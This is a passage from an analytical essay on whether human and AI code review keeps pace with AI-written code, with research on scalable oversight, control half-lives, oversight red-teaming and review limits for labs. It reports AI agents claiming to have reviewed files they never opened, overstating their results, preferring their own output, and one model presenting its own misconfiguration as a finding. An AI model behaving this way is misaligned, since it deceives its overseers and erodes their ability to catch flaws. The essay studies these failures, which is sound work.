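Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects, where human comments per line fell as output grew. By mid-2026, the rate on changes with detectable AI use had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the code grew 2.8-fold, as the median regular contributor's output did, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. So people may be giving about as much feedback as before on far more code.

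Review fell most among 42 accounts that use automation to submit huge numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by mid-2026, or about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout. Among everyone else, the human review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for other changes. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

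Other studies of open source reach conflicting conclusions, partly because they count different things as review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded human participation in 84% of them. The study counted a silent approval as no review. In the same projects, however, humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's, so much of the apparent neglect seems to come from which projects use agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work.

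*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agents' code had recovered. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human work. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

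Individual reviewers also seem to become less strict with AI agents' code as they review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

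Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because people with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. The argument isn't strong, since someone with good reason to trust a tool also has good reason to spend less time checking it. The researchers didn't measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which used the same collection of pull requests, also found rising approval but not the decline in comment quality it had predicted.

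In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, people said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes when they were unsure. This could be consistent with Yu's data, in which reviewers started out stricter with agents and then relaxed. In January 2025, they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones.

### AI reviewing its own work

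Letting agents review their own code is still unusual in public projects, although it was common in the vendor-sponsored survey that Kerner reported. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* and found AI reviews on 8.8% of them, a count that probably misses some. When AI did review an agent's work, the reviewer was usually the same product. About 208,000 pull requests had a review from the same product and about 45,000 had one from a different product, including some that had both.

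The same product can run different models, so this doesn't always mean that a model reviewed its own code. But models from one company tend to make similar mistakes, and a team that uses one product to both write and review code does little to guard against them.

AI reviewers may also leave people with more to understand. Zhong and colleagues found that code grew significantly more in size and complexity when developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than when they adopted suggestions from people. Human reviewers also went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code.

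### What people at AI labs report

AI labs have gone further than most companies in adopting AI for coding. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described a series of steps in adopting AI and placed Anthropic on the third, moving towards the fourth. On the third step, the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents, and people intervene only in exceptional cases. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself.

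Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

Some staff at AI companies say openly that they don't read or understand all the code their models write. An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has produced. Roon described this as a recent change, adding that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code".

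We can't tell from these few people's remarks how many errors the labs' reviews miss. The labs publish how much work AI does and how often people intervene, but Bodkin and colleagues found no lab that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand that work.

### Why didn't reversals increase?

If human review had been catching many serious bugs, more of them should have got through once people reviewed less. The obvious measures showed no sign of this at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week, but their likelihood of opening a new feature there rose by almost exactly the same amount, which suggests they were busier in general, not just with repairs.

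An optimist can conclude that AI reviewers did the work. The best evidence that they are capable of it comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They traced bugs that people had confirmed back to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI agents review those pull requests without telling the agents that there was a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging, so AI reviewers can catch bugs that human review misses.

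However, the company's reviewers probably weren't that good, because He's data end in April 2026 and the February 2026 model that Yang and colleagues tested found only 47.7% of the bugs. Agents also did much worse on private company code, where they more often needed information about the project that wasn't in the change itself. Like any test built from known bugs, this one leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

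A sceptic can reply that reversals are a late and narrow measure. Before a team reverses a change, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change rather than fix it. By April 2026, He and colleagues estimate, AI use had multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8, which implies that bug fixes rose from about 14% of a developer's pull requests to about 20%. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. They also identified fixes by their titles, which AI writes more uniformly, so part of the increase may not be real.

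The test of follow-up fixes would also miss many bugs. It counted only fixes that the same author opened in the same project within two weeks, so it left out any bug that a colleague fixed or that surfaced a month later.

Rapid growth also makes the share of changes that are reversed look smaller than it is. The company's output grew 3.1-fold in a little over a year, or about 9% a month if growth was steady. Suppose the company reverses 2% of its changes, six months after merging them. This month's reversals then undo changes from a month when it merged only about 60% as many, so they make up 1.2% of this month's pull requests. Under these assumptions, the true rate could rise from 2% to more than 3% while the reported share stayed at 2%.

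These measures would also miss the loss of understanding that Lin et al. expect, which shows only when something happens that the AI can't handle. He et al. conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, and they don't rule out slower damage.

### Was reading every line ever the right safeguard?

A third possible explanation is that human review wasn't catching many serious bugs in the first place. Before the target, people at He's company were approving about half of all pull requests without comment. In 2015, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford published *Code reviews do not find bugs*. According to Agarwal and colleagues, some practitioners now go further and argue that teams can leave review to AI reviewers or to the agent that wrote the code.

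Meta has put a cautious version of this idea into practice. Over one year, the lines of code in each change that people merged there more than doubled, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Meta attributes over 80% of that growth to AI agents. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that can approve and merge a change without any human review. A change has to pass several checks:

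1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as anything covered by financial reporting law.
2. A model trained on past changes estimates the risk of an incident. RADAR usually considers only the safest 20% or 50% of changes by automated tools, and the safest 5% of changes by people.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and must find only safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code.
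4. Automated tests have to pass.

When changes follow an exact rule, such as renaming a function everywhere, people can approve the rule once instead of reading every edit. This seems clearly better than having someone skim thousands of nearly identical edits.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Meta reversed them at a third of the rate of other changes, and they caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR picks changes that look safe. In the paper's example of how its risk model works, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% contain the other 40%, so even before review, each is about a thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged change. RADAR usually selects more strictly than that, so its selection of changes could account for much of the lower reversal and incident rates.

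Whatever their cause, the low rates still indicate that Meta can skip human review of routine changes with little visible harm, which leaves people more time for risky ones. But they provide little evidence about the risky changes, or about whether RADAR's AI reviewer adds much beyond the risk score.

There are two good reasons not to dismiss human review altogether. Yang and colleagues cite research in which software with more participation in review had fewer defects after release, although careful teams may both review more and write better code. Review also spreads knowledge through a team, even when it finds no bugs. Adams and colleagues think Meta's trade-off between speed and shared knowledge is favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those people usually review, but they warn that the trade-off may not stay favourable as RADAR handles more changes.

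### An experiment that could decide

A company could find out which explanation is right by randomly assigning moderate-risk changes to different kinds of review. One group would get an AI review, another a human review, a third both, and a fourth only the usual automated tests. If AI reviewers are catching most of the bugs, adding a human to the AI review should make little difference, but removing the AI should let more bugs through. If neither kind of review ever caught much, all four groups should end up with about the same number of bugs.

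The company would have to trace each bug to the change that introduced it, as Yang and colleagues did, and compare changes of the same age. This would remove the distortion that growth causes. Experts could also spend a day or more on a random sample from each group, looking for bugs that hadn't yet caused trouble.

Suppose 2% of changes in one group contain a serious bug, compared with 1% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 2,400 changes in each group, or 9,600 across all four groups. In April 2026, the 246 developers at He's company who had also been active in early 2025 produced about 12,000 pull requests. A company of that size could therefore collect enough changes within a few months, even if only a modest share were suitable, though the bugs would take longer to appear.

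Even this experiment wouldn't measure what engineers had stopped learning. To measure that, the company could have whole teams work under different review rules for a year, then ask the engineers to diagnose faults in their team's code without AI. It could also record how long each team takes to recover from a failure that its AI tools can't explain.

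## Does oversight capacity keep up with the capabilities it is meant to pace?

Even if a company measured its code review perfectly, the result would apply only to the models it was using at the time. Its next coding model will write more code, take on harder tasks and make more convincing mistakes. Its next review assistant will also be better at finding mistakes. Whether human review can set a safe pace for AI development depends on which of the two improves faster.

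### Two growth rates

Suppose a lab's reviewers, with their AI assistants, can properly review everything its AI produces today. If, to use invented rates, output quadruples and assisted review capacity triples with each new generation of models, the reviewers can properly review (3/4)ⁿ of the output after n generations.

| Generations from now | Output | Review capacity | Share reviewed | Review capacity ÷ output if the two rates are swapped |
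|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 243 | 24% | 4.2 |

After five generations, the lab could truthfully report that it reviews 243 times as much work as before, although three-quarters of its output gets no review. If review instead grew fourfold per generation and output threefold, reviewers would have time to examine everything four times. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If output still grew fourfold but review grew 3.9-fold instead of threefold, the lab would still be reviewing 88% of its output after five generations.

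If a lab uses only reviewed work, review limits how fast its output can grow. The company studied by He and colleagues didn't follow such a rule, and its output grew faster than its review.

The table also assumes that a review is as effective in the fifth generation as it is today. If mistakes become subtler, so that the same review catches 10% fewer of them with each generation, the share of mistakes caught falls to 14% of its original level by the fifth generation.

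Assistants may also cover less than they claim. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, asked 12 AI agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user, so just over half of all runs produced a misleading report. In the runs with misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. Letting agents divide the work among helpers increased coverage but didn't fix the misleading reports. This problem is easy to detect, because an ordinary program can list the files an agent opened.

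### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the overseer's rating is G and the rating of the AI trying to get past it is H, the overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

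Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it about 9%.

The researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary, based on simplified contests between many pairs of models, including debates, code inspection and role-played games of deception. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured on a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill at a contest to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increased, and level off when further ability no longer helped.

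In three of the four contests, overseers gained more from greater general ability than adversaries did. In code inspection, adversaries gained more. The more capable ones were more likely to plant flaws that worked, but they were no better at hiding them. So deception did not generally improve faster than detection as ability increased, at least among the models of early 2025.

The gap in general ability between the overseer and the adversary mattered more. When the adversary was 400 points ahead, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in three of the contests. In debate, they estimated 51.7%, close to the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. As the gap grew, the three lower rates fell further and the rate for debate stayed near chance.

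### Crossing the gap in steps

Those estimates already assume that the overseer uses the best available number of steps. This *nested* oversight is a chain of trusted generations like the one Leike proposed, so every step has to succeed. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but the chain then needs more of them, and any one could fail.

The Elo formula shows when this helps. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and that skill as an overseer and skill as an adversary both rise point for point with general ability. In one case, overseeing is easier, so an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable adversary, and in the other, neither has an advantage.

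| Steps | Chance that every step succeeds, overseer has an advantage | Chance that every step succeeds, no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | 0.01% |

Small steps help only if overseeing is easier than getting past an overseer of equal ability. Even then, the best plan in this example fails two times in three. Instead of adding steps, a lab could do much better by finding a form of oversight that gives the overseer a larger built-in advantage, such as machine-checked proof.

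The real odds could be better or worse. Engels and colleagues told the models to act deceptively, and a model with its own hidden goals may behave differently. They also treated the steps as independent, but one generation's mistakes could carry over to the next.

When each generation of AI carries a risk of losing control, shorter development cycles make that risk add up faster. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating a half-life for human control, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. If oversight of each generation has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly, the half-life is about 13.5 generations, or 13.5 years if a new generation arrives every year. If AI shortens the cycle to three months and nothing else changes, the half-life falls to less than three and a half years. A lab that speeds up fourfold would have to cut the risk per generation to about a quarter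 to keep the yearly risk the same.

### When checking costs more than producing

Catalini and colleagues offer an economic explanation of why production might outgrow review. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether something worked. As the gap between the two costs widens, people can afford to verify a smaller share of what AI produces.

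The model fits the order in which AI products became popular. The first successes were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. Companies still face pressure to use agents that work for hours, even though the results take much longer to check.

Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be able to verify work. Juniors lose training, and experts have a reason to sell their know-how as training data, which helps build their replacements. Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as something that needs continual maintenance. A fixed amount of oversight is enough only while the gap between what agents can do and what people can check stays below some threshold. Above it, the agents drift away from what people want.

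A company might try to close the gap by having AI verify AI. The paper argues that this creates false confidence, because the checker shares blind spots with the system it checks. A simple calculation shows how the company's figures could hide the problem. Let h be the share of work that people verify, a the share that only an AI checks, and m the share of flaws that the AI check misses. The company reports that it has verified

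h + a

of its work. If people catch every flaw in the work they verify, the share that is really protected is

h + a(1 − m)

Suppose 5% of all work is flawed and the AI check misses 40% of flaws.

| | Now | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Verified by people (h) | 60% | 20% |
| Checked only by AI (a) | 30% | 70% |
| Reported as verified | 90% | 90% |
| Really protected | 78% | 62% |
| Undetected flaws per 1,000 pieces of work | 11 | 19 |

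The reported share hasn't changed, but the number of undetected flaws has nearly doubled. If the two AI systems also share more errors than before, so that the check now misses 60% of flaws, the number rises to 26. Without the AI check, though, 40 flaws per 1,000 would get through. The mistake is to count an AI check as equal to a human one, because the company then sees no reason to slow down.

### Does checking have to take human time?

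The model's pessimistic conclusion depends on verification remaining limited by human time, and for some work it no longer is. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was far too long for anyone to read, but a small program could check it.

In parts of alignment research, benchmarks can measure whether a method works, so nobody has to judge whether it is promising. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report that AI agents beat 28 experienced researchers at reducing alignment failures, as measured by public benchmarks. The researchers had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks could measure success, and contrast them with hard-to-supervise tasks.

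Catalini and colleagues allow that verification can improve. In their more hopeful scenario, it grows along with AI through better tools for observing what agents do and faster training for people. The dispute is about whether it can grow fast enough.

Automating part of the checking may bring only a one-off gain. Suppose reviewers spend 70% of their checking time on tasks a program could do, such as rerunning an experiment, and 30% on deciding whether the experiment measured the right thing. Even if the first part took no time, each reviewer could handle only 3.3 times as much work. If output grows fourfold per generation, it would outgrow that gain within one generation.

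An optimist can reply that the remaining 30% isn't fixed. People can also move up a level, as Meta's engineers do when they approve one rule for renaming a function instead of thousands of edits. Each move lets an hour of judgement cover more work. Software developers have made many such moves, and nothing about human biology limits how many are left. But each one requires someone to establish that the lower level no longer needs watching. That is easy for renaming a function, but nobody has shown how to do it for deciding whether ten safety experiments share a bad assumption.

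### How much research AI does now

The labs' own figures show how fast production is growing. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Bodkin and colleagues add that AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings by its own models, so measuring how much work AI does also relies on AI evaluation.

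EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

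Agents at OpenAI also do a great deal of work in parallel. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that the ratio in its title measures how long agents run, not what they discover. At that ratio, a researcher who spent all day checking agents would have about 2.6 hours for each eight hours of agent work.

If people intervene less often in agents' work, the agents may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be noticing fewer. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest thing the labs publish to a measure of understanding, but note that it doesn't show whether someone understands the code or just keeps asking for another attempt until the output looks right. They also found that neither company has said what level of automation would make it slow down.

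### Judgement lags behind production

OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, states that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This arrangement is sensible if AI is better at doing research than at judging it, as most current evidence suggests.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing a chart to planning a study. Each model got about as much background as a new employee and one attempt with no help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

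*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The code ran and the numbers were right. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to ask why so many answers were missing, and a summary that repeated the "finding" would give her no reason to ask.

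The leading models in that test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in this round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

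A model with that preference is a poor choice for deciding which results a human should see. The problem may persist as models improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can increase it.

The two leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability but were 17 points apart on real work. A safety rule based on the index would treat them as equally good assistants.

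Another Epoch test gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a training technique as good as one people had recently published. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best result was 15% of the human technique's gain. The agents also overstated their results, so a busy reader who relied on their write-ups would have overestimated both the technique and the agent.

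Some results are more favourable to AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist had, but mostly failed to choose better questions. It also cites an analysis in which AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

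That analysis is hard to reconcile with Epoch's results, perhaps because the two define judgement differently. When the task is to choose the most promising of several experiments, researchers can find the right answer by running them all. The ability to notice that a striking result comes from a faulty setting is harder to test this way. Epoch's tests are also small and reflect one organisation's standards. They are good evidence that judgement lags now, but the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is a reason not to assume that it will lag for long.

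If AI judgement does catch up, labs will have a strong reason to hand over the decisions that OpenAI still reserves for people. They would then need to know that the AI judges well on the questions where people find that hardest to assess. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

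### Should the limit rise with capability?

Unlike a cap on computing power, a limit based on oversight capacity rises as assistants improve review. OpenAI's September report leans towards this kind of limit, since it makes any move to rapid self-improvement depend on "our ability to preserve human control", as well as on democratic decisions.

There is a good case for letting the limit rise. If assistants do let people catch more flaws, then people can safely approve more work, and holding them to the old pace would delay a lot of work without preventing much harm. Such a limit also rewards better oversight, because a lab that wants to move faster has to find more flaws per hour. Competition therefore pushes money into review. Unlike a fixed cap, the limit can also fall. If a new coding model makes subtler mistakes and reviewers start to miss them, the lab has to slow down until the reviewers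 catch up.

Oversight capacity may not keep up, because each approval helps to set the next limit. When a lab's reviewers approve a model, it becomes a better assistant that lets them approve more, so an error in measuring the assistant's value compounds. For example, a lab that can properly review ten major changes per quarter would increasingly overestimate its capacity if it concluded every quarter that better assistants had raised it by 20%, when the true figure was 10%.

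| | Changes the lab allows per quarter | Changes it can properly review | Share properly reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| After one year | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| After two years | 43 | 21 | 50% |
| After three years | 89 | 31 | 35% |

The limit has risen almost ninefold while real oversight capacity has tripled, even though nobody has broken the rule. The limit is loosest at the end, when the models are most powerful.

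As models become more capable, a missed flaw can also do more harm. If a flaw in the new model could do ten times as much harm as one in the old model, reviewers can miss only a tenth as many if expected harm is to stay the same. A limit based on how much work people can review at today's detection rate doesn't account for this, even if the lab measures that rate perfectly. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, which would make the measurements less reliable as the potential harm from missed flaws grows.

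Most of the optimist's case assumes a limit based on real oversight capacity. The compounding error arises when the lab bases the limit on something easier to count, such as throughput. Better measurement would settle much of that disagreement, but not the question of stakes. To deserve people's confidence, a limit would have to rise with the ability to catch flaws and fall with the damage a missed flaw could do.

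### Counting only what tests have shown

Several existing proposals for slowing AI development do not rely on oversight capacity. Bodkin and colleagues mention checkpoints based on what a model can do, caps on the computing power a lab spends on making models more capable, and a required delay before a lab may use a new model for AI research. None of these requires evidence that people understand the work, so Bodkin and colleagues want to add comprehension audits that a lab must pass before continuing.

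The delay would stop each newly approved model from immediately helping to approve the next, giving people time to test an assistant before relying on it. But it would also mean overseeing new models with older assistants, and the Elo formula gives an idea of how much this would weaken oversight. If an overseer with ten-to-one odds of success falls another 100 points behind, its odds fall to about 5.6 to one, and its chance of failure rises from 9% to 15%. The delay is worthwhile only if testing the older assistant makes it more reliable than the newer one would be.

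Another approach is to raise the limit only in line with results on cases where testers already know the answer. Suppose an assistant lets a team review 300 changes a week and finds 90% of the flaws testers have planted. The team could claim credit for 270 changes. A stricter rule would use the lowest detection rate reasonably consistent with the test, here the bottom of a 95% confidence interval.

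| Planted flaws found | Lowest plausible detection rate | Weekly reviews credited |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% | 179 |
| 45 of 50 | 79% | 236 |
| 450 of 500 | 87% | 261 |

Under this rule, uncertainty slows a lab down, and the lab can raise its limit by testing more. The credit should expire whenever the lab changes the model that does the work or the model that checks it, because the old result is weak evidence about the new pair. Testers outside the lab should choose which flaws to plant, because the lab would be tempted to choose easy ones.

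One possible test is *oversight red-teaming*, a proposal by Chan and colleagues that Bodkin and colleagues describe. A lab tells an AI to undermine the lab's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its normal oversight detects this. Chan and colleagues also propose that labs look back at the defects they eventually found and record how serious each was, who had reviewed it and how long it took to find. These records cover real defects, but too late to prevent them. Red-teaming can test oversight before anything goes wrong, though only against the kinds of sabotage the testers ask for.

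Counting only what people can do unaided would be too strict, because it would give no credit for an assistant that finds real bugs. But unaided tests are useful for measuring how much checking people could still do if the assistant failed. A lab could set its limit from tests of people working with the assistant, and require a minimum unaided score before anyone's approval counts.

If only one lab adopted these rules, it would probably fall behind its competitors. Catalini and colleagues want companies to be legally liable for the harm unverified work causes, to remove the advantage of deploying it. They also want governments to treat reliable test answers as a public good. That would suit these rules, because each company has little reason to pay for hidden test cases that mainly reveal its own weaknesses.

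No such answers exist for the most important judgement, whether a new model is safe enough to build on. Under a strict reading of the rule, AI assistance would then earn no credit, and the decision would take as long as human experts need to work through the evidence. A lab makes thousands of code changes a day but decides whether to trust a new generation of models only a few times a year, so it may be able to spend months of expert time on each decision. But the evidence reaching those experts comes from the thousands of smaller pieces of work. If AI has produced, checked and summarised most of them, the experts may spend those months on evidence that leaves out what they needed to see.
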